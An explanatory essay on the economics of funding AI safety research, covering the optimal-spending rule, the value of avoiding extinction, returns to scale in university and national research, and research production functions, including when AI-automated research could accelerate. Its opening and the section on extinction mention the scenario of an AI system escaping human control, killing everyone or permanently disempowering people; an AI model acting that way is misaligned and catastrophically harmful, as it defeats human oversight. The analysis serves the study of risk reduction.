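# Returns to scale in research and the cost-benefit analysis of reducing human extinction risk

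## The question and the economic terms it needs

Cost-benefit analysis compares a policy's costs and benefits in one unit, usually money, to decide whether to pursue the policy and how far. Governments routinely use it for issues like road safety and air pollution. Since the early 2000s, a small group of economists and philosophers has applied it to the risk of human extinction, and much of their recent work concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Many AI researchers take seriously the possibility that a system more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. AI safety research is work to prevent this, such as finding ways to make systems pursue the aims their developers intend and testing them for dangerous behaviour.

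Funding for this work is growing. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic grant-maker, supports the safety nonprofit Redwood Research with a $36 million grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and linked it to two companies' stock-market listings.

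A government or foundation that could spend ten or a hundred times as much as it does now on reducing the risk of human extinction would want to know whether the benefits justify the extra cost. The answer depends on how likely extinction is, what avoiding it is worth, and how much each additional dollar reduces the risk. Of these, economists have the strongest basis for estimating the value of avoiding extinction and the weakest for estimating how spending affects the risk.

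### The spending rule

Spending on safety should rise as long as another dollar lowers the risk of extinction by enough to be worth more than a dollar. It should stop rising when the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety, because any further spending would buy less than it costs.

To put this in symbols, let x be the amount a society spends on safety over some period, p(x) the probability of extinction given that spending, and V the value in dollars of avoiding extinction for certain. The society gives up x, and it still faces an expected loss of p(x) × V. It does best where the sum of the two, x + p(x) × V, is smallest. That happens where

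−p′(x) × V = 1,

with p′(x) standing for the change in the probability per extra dollar (a negative number, if the research works). This is the rule again: the fall in risk from the last dollar, times the value of avoiding extinction, equals one dollar.

A rearrangement makes the rule easier to use. The elasticity of risk to spending, written η, is the percentage fall in extinction risk produced by one per cent more spending. Putting it into the equation gives

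x = η × p × V.

Suppose that the risk is 1 per cent, that V, the value of avoiding extinction, is $1,000 trillion, and that η is 0.001, so that a 1 per cent increase in spending reduces the risk by 0.001 per cent of its current level. The society should then spend about $10 billion. If η is 0.01, it should spend about $100 billion. A tenfold error in any of the three quantities changes the answer tenfold, so a careful estimate of V is of little use to a funder whose estimate of η may be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

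Charles Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, derives a version of this rule for a person who divides income between consumption and safety. At the optimum, the loss from consuming one dollar less today equals the gain from the slightly better chance of survival that the dollar buys. He writes the ratio of safety spending to consumption as the product of three factors, which he calls the effectiveness of spending, the risk to be mitigated and the value of life (measured in years of consumption). Multiplying both sides by consumption gives the formula above, except that the dollar value of staying alive shrinks as people give up more consumption, because each further dollar given up hurts them more. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is optimal in most of the scenarios he considers.

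The equation is a test to apply at each level of spending, because p and η both change as x grows. Where η × p × V exceeds current spending, the society should spend more. The test finds the best budget only if each further dollar achieves less than the one before. If research achieves nothing until the effort is very large and then solves the problem, the early dollars all fail the test even though the whole programme may be well worth its price. A funder who suspects this has to compare the total costs and benefits of different budgets, including spending nothing.

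A foundation makes a slightly different comparison because its budget is more or less fixed. A dollar for AI safety is a dollar less for malaria or pandemic preparedness, so the last dollar of safety research has to do as much good as the last dollar of those other grants. The foundation still needs p, V and η to work out what the safety grant achieves.

Willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a benefit, is a simpler calculation that is sometimes confused with the rule. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compare a world in which advanced AI is risky with one in which it is certain to turn out well but people give up a fixed fraction of consumption every year. They find that society would pay at least 10 per cent of its consumption for the safe world, even at the low end of AI experts' risk estimates. Actual spending on AI safety is close to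 zero per cent of GDP, and they call the underinvestment "colossal". But the 10 per cent is what society would pay to eliminate the risk, an option that isn't available at any price. If money does little to lower the risk, the optimal budget can be small even when willingness to pay is large.

Models that do include the effect of spending on risk have so far had to assume its size. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that can shift computing power from serving its customers to safety research. In one scenario, the shift cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. Gan says that such figures come from a conditional scenario built on judgments about risk, and the size of the fall depends on how productive the scenario assumes safety research to be. Jones also assumes the effectiveness of spending, and he varies it over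 a wide range because he has no measurement of it.

### Extinction and the value of a life

Extinction risk is the probability that the human species ends within a stated period. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, defines extinction as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act." Existential risk also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a world in which people survive but AI systems hold power over them forever.

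Writers sometimes use "extinction risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably. Jones puts "existential risk" in his title but models everyone dying, which is extinction. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for the coming century first as the odds of extinction and later as the odds of existential catastrophe. The distinction matters when someone puts a probability into the formula. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which the Australian Treasury lecture also reports, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answers were 5 or 10 per cent depending on the wording. Some unknown part of that probability is for disempowerment. A funder who multiplies all of it by the value of the lives that extinction would end overstates the expected loss, unless permanent disempowerment is as bad as death.

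Existing estimates may be too rough to distinguish extinction from other existential disasters. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, reports in *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016) that estimates of the probability of an existential disaster before 2100 typically range from 10 to 20 per cent, and that an earlier survey about extinction alone gave 19 per cent. Extinction is only one kind of existential disaster, so if both figures were right, the other kinds would have almost no probability.

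Economists put a money value on avoiding deaths by looking at what people pay for small reductions in danger. Suppose that 1,000 people each face a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $10,000 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death divided by the size of the cut, so in this example it is $10 million. Jones notes that US government agencies use figures of about that size or higher when they set safety policy. The $10 million is not a price anyone would accept to die, and none of the 1,000 people needs to have that much money.

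A funder can use this value to get a first estimate of V. For a country of 100 million people, at $10 million each, V is $1,000 trillion, as in the example above. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million is then worth $1 billion, and a $100 million grant breaks even if it lowers the risk by one in ten million. That is a small reduction, but nobody can measure whether a given grant achieves it.

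The figure counts extinction as 100 million separate deaths, places no value on people not yet born, and excludes the benefits of safety research to other countries. The Australian Treasury lecture describes the survival of the species as a global public good. If one country pays to lower the risk, every country gains, so each government has reason to hope that others will pay. A government that counts only its own citizens will therefore spend less than would be best for the world as a whole.

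### Returns to scale and the cost of the next step

How much spending reduces extinction risk depends partly on how research output grows with effort. Economists use two similar terms for this, with different meanings. Returns to scale describe how output responds when all inputs grow in the same proportion. If doubling both the number of researchers and their equipment more than doubles output, returns to scale are increasing. If output exactly doubles, they are constant, and if it less than doubles, they are decreasing. Diminishing marginal returns mean that each further unit of spending or effort achieves less than the one before.

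A hypothetical safety programme in the same country of 100 million people employs 10,000 researchers, gives each a computer cluster, costs $10 billion and produces 10,000 findings. Doubling both the researchers and the clusters raises the cost to $20 billion and the output to 20,000 findings, so returns to scale are constant. If the country doubles only the researchers, who must then share the clusters, it might get 14,000 findings. The second 10,000 researchers would add only 4,000 findings, so the marginal returns to hiring diminish even though returns to scale are constant.

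The country values findings only for how much they lower the risk. Suppose researchers tackle the easiest dangers to reduce first, so that the first 10,000 findings lower the probability of extinction by 20 in a million and the next 10,000 by only 6 in a million. Spending then has diminishing marginal returns even when the country doubles every input.

| Total spending | Findings | Total fall in risk | Average cost of a one-in-a-million cut | Marginal cost of a one-in-a-million cut |
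| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 billion | 10,000 | 20 in a million | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| $20 billion | 20,000 | 26 in a million | $0.77 billion | $1.67 billion |

Average cost is everything spent so far divided by everything achieved so far. Marginal cost is the same ratio for the latest step alone, here the latest $10 billion. A one-in-a-million cut in risk is worth $1 billion to this country. The $20 billion programme achieves such cuts at an average cost of $0.77 billion each, so it is better than no programme. But the second $10 billion buys a fall in risk worth only $6 billion, so the country would do better to stop at or near the first $10 billion.

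An average can also overstate the cost of the next step. A country that has spent nothing and looks up the average cost of the full programme will believe that its first steps cost $0.77 billion each, when they cost $0.50 billion. AI Impacts says that its own estimates may overstate the cost of a small increase in work on AI in the same way, because they are based on complete solutions to other dangers and so include the later, less productive spending. In 2016, when hardly anyone had spent money on the problem, it was reasonable to guess that the field was still at the early, more productive stage.

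Increasing returns to scale would not by themselves justify the second $10 billion. Doubling the programme might yield 25,000 findings because larger teams share tools and results, but the extra findings could still concern minor dangers. Evidence about returns to scale in research covers only the "findings" column of the table, and a funder also needs the columns to its right.

### The two AI Impacts articles

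In the summer of 2016, AI Impacts published two short articles relevant to different parts of this problem. It wrote them for different purposes and presented both sets of results as provisional.

The article on costs, by Michael Wulfsohn, appeared on 4 August 2016. It was meant to supply the cost side of a cost-benefit analysis of reducing the extinction risk from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wulfsohn had no cost data for AI, so he used defence against asteroids and action on climate change as stand-ins. He estimated that lowering the probability of extinction by one in ten thousand would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year. He thought that even a range this wide could support firm conclusions, since the benefits might exceed the costs by many orders of magnitude. That reasoning can show that some spending is worthwhile, but not how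 much, because the right budget depends on the cost of each further reduction in risk.

Wulfsohn also considered cost-benefit analysis better suited to measures that money can buy, such as research into safety mechanisms, than to those that need not have a net cost to society, such as an agreement not to race to build superintelligence. He focused on extinction rather than the broader category of existential risk to match a companion article on benefits, which he described as forthcoming. A decade later, AI Impacts' wiki still lists only the costs article in its section on evaluation.

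AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* was published on 6 July 2016, a month before the costs article. The group wanted to build a quantitative model of an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and was not studying safety budgets. Returns to scale matter to such a model because an AI researcher might be copied onto more hardware faster and more cheaply than a university can train a person. If doubling research effort more than doubles output, this copying has more scope to become self-reinforcing. AI Impacts looked for studies of how research output grows when all inputs grow together. In what it called an incomplete review, it reported increasing returns for whole countries and mixed results for universities. The studies count papers, citations and patents across many subjects, and none measures how a paper on AI safety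 affects extinction risk.

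## Returns to scale in the research of universities and countries

The eight studies in AI Impacts' review appeared between 1988 and 2008. Most use data envelopment analysis, a method for ranking organisations by how much output they get from their inputs. Operations researchers introduced it in 1978 to identify inefficient organisations. Its results on returns to scale are a by-product, and they are easy to misread if you don't know how the method produces them.

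### How data envelopment analysis works

Take three university departments. Researchers are their only input and papers their only output.

| Department | Researchers | Papers | Papers per researcher | Scale efficiency | Returns to scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 67% | Increasing |
| Middle | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 100% | Constant |
| Large | 40 | 44 | 1.1 | 73% | Decreasing |

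The method gives each department two scores. One assumes constant returns to scale, so if the middle department produces 1.5 papers per researcher, a department of any size could do the same. The frontier, which is the most a department of each size could produce, is then a straight line from zero through the middle department. On that line, the small department's 10 researchers would produce 15 papers. They produce 10, so the department scores 67 per cent. The large department produces 44 papers, compared with 60 on the line, so it scores 73 per cent.

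The other score drops this assumption and compares each department with what is possible at its own size, based on the data. The frontier is now a bent line from the small department through the middle one to the large one. All three lie on it, so they each score 100 per cent. Scale efficiency is the constant-returns score divided by this one. In this example, the method attributes the whole shortfall of the small and large departments to their size.

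The slope of the bent frontier gives the last column. The middle department has twice as many researchers as the small one and three times as many papers, so the small department has increasing returns. The large department has twice as many researchers as the middle one but only 47 per cent more papers, so it has decreasing returns.

When one department sets the benchmark, "increasing returns" only means that a department is smaller than the most productive one. If the large department had published 64 papers, its 1.6 papers per researcher would have made it the benchmark, and the middle department would have switched from constant to increasing returns without any change in its own work. The method also treats the three departments as one department at three sizes. But if the small one has weak researchers or works on an unfashionable subject, doubling it won't produce 30 papers.

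Real studies have several inputs and outputs, and usually nobody knows how many articles a doctoral thesis is worth. The method therefore gives each organisation the weights that produce its highest score. An organisation that leads on any single ratio, such as papers per dollar, scores 100 per cent. As AI Impacts points out, at least one organisation in every sample is rated fully efficient, even though no real organisation is.

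### Countries

Two of the eight studies compare whole countries, and in both, most countries had increasing returns. Wang and Huang (2007) measured 30 countries, with patents and journal articles as outputs, and found increasing returns in more than two-thirds of them after allowing for differences in national circumstances. *Measuring Productivity of Research in Economics* (Kocher, Luptácik and Sutter, 2001), the working paper behind the 2006 article in the review, compares economics research in 21 rich countries by their publications in ten leading journals. The inputs were national spending on research and development (R&D), the number of universities with an economics department, and population. The United States had constant returns and the other 20 countries had increasing returns, so Kocher and his colleagues conclude that those 20 could become more efficient by expanding.

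That conclusion is much weaker than it looks. The United States had the best ratio of publications to inputs, so it was the only benchmark under constant returns. It was also the largest country in the sample, so the analysis was bound to find increasing returns in the other 20, regardless of how their output would change if they expanded.

The size of the effect is more informative than its direction. Germany would have needed 27 times as many publications to match the American rate, but operating at the most productive size would have raised its output by only about 7 per cent. For the eight most populous countries after the United States, the gain is between 4 and 11 per cent. It is large only for some of the small countries, such as Ireland, where output would have been almost six times as high. But Ireland had only two publications in this sample, and two more would have halved the estimate.

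The benchmark also depends on which journals and countries are in the data. Kocher and colleagues repeated the analysis with 15 journals, including *The Economic Journal*, where about half the authors were from the United Kingdom. In one version, the United Kingdom replaced the United States on the frontier, and the United States and Japan switched to decreasing returns. Israel was not among the 21 countries, although from 1980 to 1998 it had about 31 publications per university in the ten journals, compared with fewer than 9 for the United States. If Israel kept that lead in the 1990s, including it would have put a country with six economics departments on the frontier, and some of the larger countries might then have had decreasing returns.

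More recent work differs on which countries are most productive. In *The Productive Efficiency of Science and Technology Worldwide*, Ferro and Romero (2021) found that, assuming constant returns to scale, the traditional leaders in science were not fully efficient, while some small countries with limited resources were. When they allowed for the conditions in which each country works, both groups were efficient. If small countries set the benchmark, larger ones will tend to show decreasing returns, the opposite of the older result.

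Leydesdorff and Wagner (2009), in *Macro-level Indicators of the Relations between Research Funding and Research Output*, related government spending on academic research to each country's share of the world's publications. They found that raising this share gets more expensive over time. This could happen without diminishing marginal returns, because a country's share also depends on how much other countries publish. When China publishes more, another country has to publish more, and so spend more, to keep its share, even if its cost per paper hasn't changed.

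### Universities and research groups

Four of the six university studies count teaching as well as research, so they are a poor guide to research alone. The American one, *Some Statistical and DEA Evaluations of Relative Efficiencies* (Ahn, Charnes and Cooper, 1988), found decreasing returns on average, according to AI Impacts. *Investigating technical and scale efficiencies of Australian universities through data envelopment analysis* (Avkiran, 2001) used data from 1995 and found high scale efficiency. AI Impacts summarises the result as constant returns at most universities, while Avkiran emphasises that "more universities" had decreasing returns and could shrink. Both can be true if most universities were at the best size and most of the rest were above it.

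*Data envelopment analysis and its application to the measurement of efficiency* (Johnes 2006) covered more than 100 English institutions in 2000/01. The inputs included students, administrative spending, and interest and depreciation, and the outputs were degrees and research. Scale efficiency was high on average, so most institutions had close to constant returns. Johnes also recalculated the efficiency scores on many resampled versions of the data, and found that the gap between the most and least efficient institutions was statistically significant. Such a gap is much easier to detect than whether a middling university has increasing rather than constant returns.

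*Efficiency analysis of university departments* (Kao and Hung, 2008), the remaining study that includes teaching, compared the departments of one Taiwanese university. The inputs were staff, operating expenses and floor space, and the outputs were teaching hours, publications and external grants. AI Impacts reports increasing returns in the five departments whose size was furthest from optimal, but gives no figure for the university as a whole.

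Counting grants as an output is odd from a funder's point of view, since a department then looks more productive just for receiving money. Johnes and Johnes (1993), in *Measuring the Research Performance of UK Economics Departments*, tried external funding as an input instead and found that their results depended on whether they included it. Theirs is one of the two studies of university research without teaching, and AI Impacts records its overall result as constant returns to scale.

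The other study is Dutch and comes closest to providing evidence on the size of research teams. Cherchye and Vanden Abeele (2002), in *On Research Efficiency*, studied 79 research programmes in economics and business at eight universities. A programme is a group of researchers working on a common theme. The inputs were doctoral students and other research staff. The outputs were dissertations, articles in refereed international journals, and articles in the best of those journals. Since research takes time to appear in print, the study compared each year's output with the staff of that year and the two years before.

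Cherchye and Vanden Abeele calculated each programme's efficiency and then ran a regression to see whether it rose or fell with the number of staff, rather than relying on the method's returns-to-scale labels. They found no significant effect of size across all programmes, but they did find some within single specialisms. In macroeconomics and applied mathematics, efficiency rose with size and then fell, while in accounting and finance the smallest and largest programmes were more efficient than those in between.

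These patterns come from six programmes in macroeconomics, six in applied mathematics and twelve in accounting and finance, observed over three years with overlapping staff figures. Cherchye and Vanden Abeele tested ten specialisms, so one or two patterns could have turned up by chance, though this is less likely for the macroeconomics result because it is strong. They don't give a best size for a programme because they think the estimate would be too imprecise.

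They also found that programmes with more external funding were more efficient. This might suggest that grants improve research, but, as they acknowledge, good programmes also find it easier to win grants. The paper also defines external funding as the share of staff paid from internal sources. If this is not a misprint, programmes with more external funding were less efficient. Either way, the finding is about the share of a programme's staff paid with outside money, not about whether one large grant achieves more than several small ones.

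Efficiency scores also depend on the choice of measures. Average efficiency in the Dutch study was 62 per cent in the main version, 76 per cent when the researchers separated staff by source of funding, and 72 per cent when they added books to the outputs. Part of the increase arises because each extra measure gives an organisation another way to score well. Johnes and Yu (2006), in *Measuring the research performance of Chinese higher education institutions*, also found that the scores of more than 100 Chinese universities depended on whether reputation among experts counted as an output.

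For a funder, the most serious limitation is probably the lack of comparable effect sizes. A scale efficiency of 90 per cent in England measures distance from the best English institutions, while the same score in Taiwan measures distance from the best departments of one university. Averaging the two would be meaningless, so the eight studies can suggest whether returns to scale are increasing or decreasing, but not how much more research a doubled budget would buy.

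### From papers to useful knowledge

Extra papers are valuable only if someone can use what is in them, so a funder needs to know more than how many a doubled budget would produce. The Dutch study has rare evidence on whether more productive programmes are also more useful. A committee of experts had rated the programmes from 1 to 5 on quality, productivity, relevance and long-term viability. For the economics programmes, Cherchye and Vanden Abeele compared these ratings with the efficiency scores they had calculated. The correlation was 0.54 with productivity, 0.38 with quality and −0.02 with relevance, meaning usefulness to professionals and policymakers. The programmes that published the most relative to their staff were, in the experts' opinion, no more useful than the others. This evidence covers only one subject in one small country, but it is a reason to worry about using paper counts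 as a stand-in for useful knowledge.

Some of the counts are also poor measures of research activity. Kocher and colleagues counted every author of a paper separately, so an article with three American authors added three to the American total. A country's total could therefore rise just because its papers listed more authors.

Limited journal space causes a subtler problem. The ten journals published about 550 articles a year during the study period, and they would probably still publish a similar number if every country doubled its number of economists. A country that adds economists can publish more articles in these journals, but mostly by displacing articles from other countries. A study of this kind could therefore find increasing returns in every small country even if the world gained nothing from more economists.

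Citations and patents are also flawed measures of research. When a field doubles in size, twice as many people can cite its papers, so citations per paper can rise without the papers improving. Patents cover inventions that someone hopes to profit from, so a way of testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour may never be patented.

Economists can estimate the financial return on R&D instead of counting papers. *Measuring the Returns to R&D* (Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen, 2009) reviews this approach. Financial returns are closer to what a funder wants to know about a new drug or a faster chip. They are less useful for AI safety, because the main benefit of successful safety research is preventing a catastrophe, and sales and productivity figures don't measure that benefit.

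### Enlarging a young field

None of the eight studies measures how the output of a whole research field changes as the field grows. This matters because a university can expand by hiring good people from its rivals, whereas a field can grow only by training new researchers or attracting them from other subjects. Evidence that large departments do well may only show that they are good at recruiting.

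AI Impacts suggests that increasing returns for countries combined with decreasing returns for universities could mean that countries have too few universities and that most of those are too big, perhaps because large institutions suffer from bureaucracy. For AI safety funders, the equivalent advice would be to start new research groups rather than enlarge existing ones. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is thin. Not all of the university studies found decreasing returns, and one of the two country studies would have reported increasing returns for every country but the United States regardless of the actual returns.

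Data envelopment analysis could rank AI safety groups if there were agreed measures of their output. But it could not show whether the field as a whole is productive, because the best group would score 100 per cent even if every group were working on the wrong problem.

Constant returns are a sensible starting assumption for the number of findings, as in the earlier example of a programme with 10,000 researchers. A funder should also try higher and lower returns, because the Dutch results differ even between branches of economics. These studies would not justify a budget that makes sense only if returns are increasing.

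The studies also compare organisations from the same period, which could draw on much the same published knowledge. A young field adds to that knowledge as it grows. Later researchers can use earlier discoveries, but they may also find that the easy problems have already been solved. Comparing large and small departments from the same period misses both effects. To study them, economists need the research production function, which relates new knowledge to research effort and existing knowledge.

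## How economists model the growth of knowledge from research effort

The research production function is a formula for how much new knowledge a field or an economy produces in a year:

dA/dt = a × S^λ × A^φ.

Here A is the stock of knowledge, S is research effort, dA/dt is how fast the stock grows, and a is a constant that depends on the units. Nobody can count knowledge directly, so economists infer A from something it improves, such as crop yields or the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. The exponent λ describes the effect of more people working at once, and φ describes the effect of what earlier researchers found.

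### The two exponents

If the duplication exponent, λ, is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new knowledge. If λ is 0.5, doubling them multiplies the flow by only about 1.41, and it takes four times as many researchers to double the flow. λ falls below 1 when teams race each other to the same result, or when a growing field has to recruit less able people. It can exceed 1 if researchers gain more from specialising and sharing tools than they lose to duplication. If S includes equipment as well as people, returns to scale at a given moment are decreasing when λ is below 1, constant when it is 1 and increasing when it is above 1.

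The knowledge exponent, φ, matters over time. The table shows how doubling a field's knowledge, while research effort stays the same, affects the amount of new knowledge produced per year and the stock's annual percentage growth.

| φ | New knowledge per year | Percentage growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | halves | falls to a quarter |
| 0 | stays the same | halves |
| 0.5 | rises 1.41 times | falls to 71% of its old rate |
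| 1 | doubles | stays the same |
| 1.5 | rises 2.83 times | rises 1.41 times |

When φ is 0.5, the researchers produce more new knowledge each year than they used to, but the stock of knowledge grows by a smaller percentage. Economists have argued for years about whether ideas have become harder to find, and in this case the answer depends on which of these two measures one uses.

### From Romer to Jones

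In Paul Romer's influential 1990 growth model, both exponents are 1. Dividing both sides of the formula by A then gives a growth rate of a × S. Doubling the number of researchers therefore permanently doubles the growth rate, which economists call a scale effect.

Romer's model didn't fit the evidence, because rich countries had greatly increased their research effort since the Second World War without a matching rise in their growth rates. Charles Jones made this case in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) and proposed a modified version of the model in which φ is less than 1.

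With φ below 1, the growth rate is a × S^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). As knowledge accumulates, the denominator rises, so a constant number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To keep the growth rate steady, S^λ has to rise as fast as A^(1−φ). If research effort grows at n per cent a year, this happens when knowledge grows at

g = λ × n ÷ (1 − φ).

For example, if λ is 0.5, φ is 0 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year. If research effort stops growing, the economy's growth rate eventually falls towards zero, although new discoveries continue. Long-run growth therefore depends on things like population growth, which limits how long the number of researchers can keep rising.

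In this model, a one-off doubling of researchers still speeds up growth for a while and permanently raises the stock of knowledge, by a factor that approaches 2^(λ/(1−φ)). If λ and φ are both 0.5, the flow of new knowledge immediately rises by a factor of 1.41, but the stock eventually approaches twice what it would have been, because the extra discoveries help later researchers. The ratio λ/(1−φ) thus describes the long-run return to research effort, part of which a funder would miss by looking only at the first year's output.

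Young (1995), in *Growth Without Scale Effects*, offered another possible explanation for the missing scale effect. A larger market supports more kinds of product, and each kind may need its own research. In his example, a larger population leads firms to develop more types of contraceptive. If each type needs continued improvement, total research rises without making any one type improve faster. Research on each product could then be as productive as ever, even though the economy seems to get less from its researchers. To test this, economists had to track individual products.

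### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. It calculates that number by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so that a pay rise isn't counted as extra research effort.

A well-known example of falling research productivity is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. The doubling continued at much the same pace from the early 1970s to the 2010s, but by the end it took more than 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore fell to less than an eighteenth of its starting level. Over about 43 years, that is a fall of roughly 7 per cent a year, or a halving every ten years.

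Bloom and his colleagues also found other declines in research productivity. Across the American economy, it has fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s, or more than 5 per cent a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed. For new drugs, research productivity fell by about 3.5 per cent a year. They also examined crop yields, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and the records of individual firms. Because research productivity fell within single products, Young's explanation cannot account for all of the decline.

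If λ is 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(φ−1), so the declines imply values of φ. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, so 1 − φ is 7 divided by 35, or 0.2, and φ is 0.8. The same method gives a φ of about −2 for the American economy. If λ is less than 1, some of the decline is due to duplication and φ is higher in both cases.

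When φ is 0.8, existing knowledge greatly helps researchers produce new knowledge. Doubling the transistors on a chip meant adding a few thousand in 1971 and billions by 2014, so each researcher was adding far more in absolute terms. When φ is −2, doubling the stock of knowledge cuts the flow of new knowledge to a quarter.

Critics have focused on this choice of units. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, drew mainly on American agriculture, one of the original paper's leading examples. They object that the finding depends on defining ideas so that a constant flow of them produces a constant percentage rate of productivity growth. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also asked why that should be the benchmark.

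The objection is correct about the words "harder to find", but it doesn't undermine the evidence that steady research effort fails to produce steady percentage growth. If we measure a technology by the square of A instead of A, a φ of −0.5 becomes 0.25. This changes its sign, and with it the answer to whether old discoveries help or hinder new ones. But a φ below 1 stays below 1, so the result about growth holds under both measures. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, reviewed the responses to Bloom and his colleagues and found considerable agreement about what the data show, despite the intense debate. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, he describes the common pattern as a continual rise in the research needed for each further improvement.

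A field with a constant budget will probably make slower percentage progress as it matures. The estimates of φ, from −2 to 0.8, vary too widely to predict how much progress will slow in a new field. Both estimates also rely on decades of measured output, which a new field doesn't have.

### How increasing returns and falling productivity can both hold

AI Impacts' review reported increasing returns to scale for countries. This is compatible with falling research productivity because the studies of countries compare places at one time, when A is roughly the same everywhere, so their results reflect λ. Bloom and his colleagues follow a technology over decades, during which A grows, so their results also depend on φ.

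Suppose that λ is 1.1 and φ is 0.5, and that one country has twice as many researchers as another. In any given year, the first country produces 2.14 times as much new knowledge as the second, so returns to scale are increasing. Over the next forty years, both countries double their researchers and the shared stock of knowledge grows eightfold. Each country then produces about six times as much new knowledge a year as before. But because the stock is eight times larger, the growth rate each country contributes is 76 per cent of what it was. Each country also has twice as many researchers, so research productivity has fallen to 38 per cent of its original level.

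The evidence for increasing returns among countries remains weak, and the example shows only that the two findings are compatible.

Another kind of increasing returns, in the output of a whole economy, is better founded. Charles Jones (1998), in *Growth*, traces it to ideas being nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. An economy with twice as many workers and machines could produce twice as many goods with its existing ideas. If some of the extra people discover new ideas, it produces more than twice as many, even if each discovery takes more researchers than the last. A larger population raises either the long-run growth rate, as in Romer's model, or the long-run level of income, as in Jones's.

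### When AI does the research

In all of these models, the number of researchers is limited by the number of people. AI could remove that limit. Suppose that A is the efficiency of AI software, and that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and S can be written as c × A, with c a constant. Putting this into the research production function gives

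dA/dt = a × (c × A)^λ × A^φ = a × c^λ × A^(λ+φ).

Dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). It rises as knowledge accumulates if

λ + φ > 1.

With a fixed number of human researchers, growth would accelerate only if φ alone exceeded 1, and the evidence is against that. Full automation lowers that threshold by λ, so growth accelerates if λ + φ exceeds 1. If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, the sum is 0.8, and each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 13 per cent, so the boost from AI fades. If λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.5, the sum is 1.3, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 23 per cent. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take under ten months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about five years and four months. No real technology can do that, so the exponents would have to fall at some point. The condition therefore determines whether progress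 speeds up at the current values, but not how far it will go.

Research can accelerate even while research productivity falls. With λ at 1, the chip figures give a sum of 1.8, which would be well over the threshold if each doubling of chip density also doubled the number of AI researchers. The figures for the American economy give a sum of about −1. Whether AI research would speed itself up therefore depends on how steeply it is getting harder, and a general finding that ideas are getting harder to find is not enough to determine this.

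Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a reason why the bar might be lower still. A company trains a model once and can then run many copies of it. With twice the computing power, it can run twice as many copies of a better model. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training can replace roughly a tenfold increase in the computing power used to run the model. Doubling both would then quadruple output. In a simple economy where AI systems make chips and use them to make more chips, growth accelerates. But the trade-off between training and running a model holds only over a limited range, usually a few factors of ten. The example also assumes that chips never wear out and that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers, which amounts to setting λ at 1.

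### Bottlenecks

A more serious problem with the simple condition is that AI might do only some of the research. Drug development needs clinical trials as well as ideas, and faster thinking doesn't make patients respond to treatment sooner.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a large set of tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make as much progress as it can. A parameter θ describes how far success at one task can make up for weakness at another. When θ is 1, output is the ordinary average across tasks, so great speed at one task makes up for slowness at others. When θ is −1, output is the harmonic mean, like the average speed of a car over several stretches of road of equal length. The slow stretches take up most of the time, so going faster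 on the others barely helps.

Suppose that θ is −1, that machines account for a third of research spending (Jones's rough figure from American and OECD data), and that machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. Those tasks no longer slow down the rest, which makes research 1.5 times as fast. They also stop costing anything, so the laboratory can spend 1.5 times as much on the tasks that people do. Together, these changes multiply the rate of progress by 2.25. If AI can improve only half of the machine tasks, because the others involve things like microscopes and buildings, infinite intelligence multiplies the rate of progress by just 1.44.

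Taking over more tasks has a much larger effect. If people initially do half of the tasks, a tenfold increase in progress requires AI to take over about half of those, however capable the AI is. The figures below assume the same θ and spending share, and infinitely capable AI.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible increase in the rate of progress |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.25 times |
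| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Less capable machines can also produce a tenfold increase if they do enough of the work. If AI takes over 80 per cent of the human tasks, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as before.

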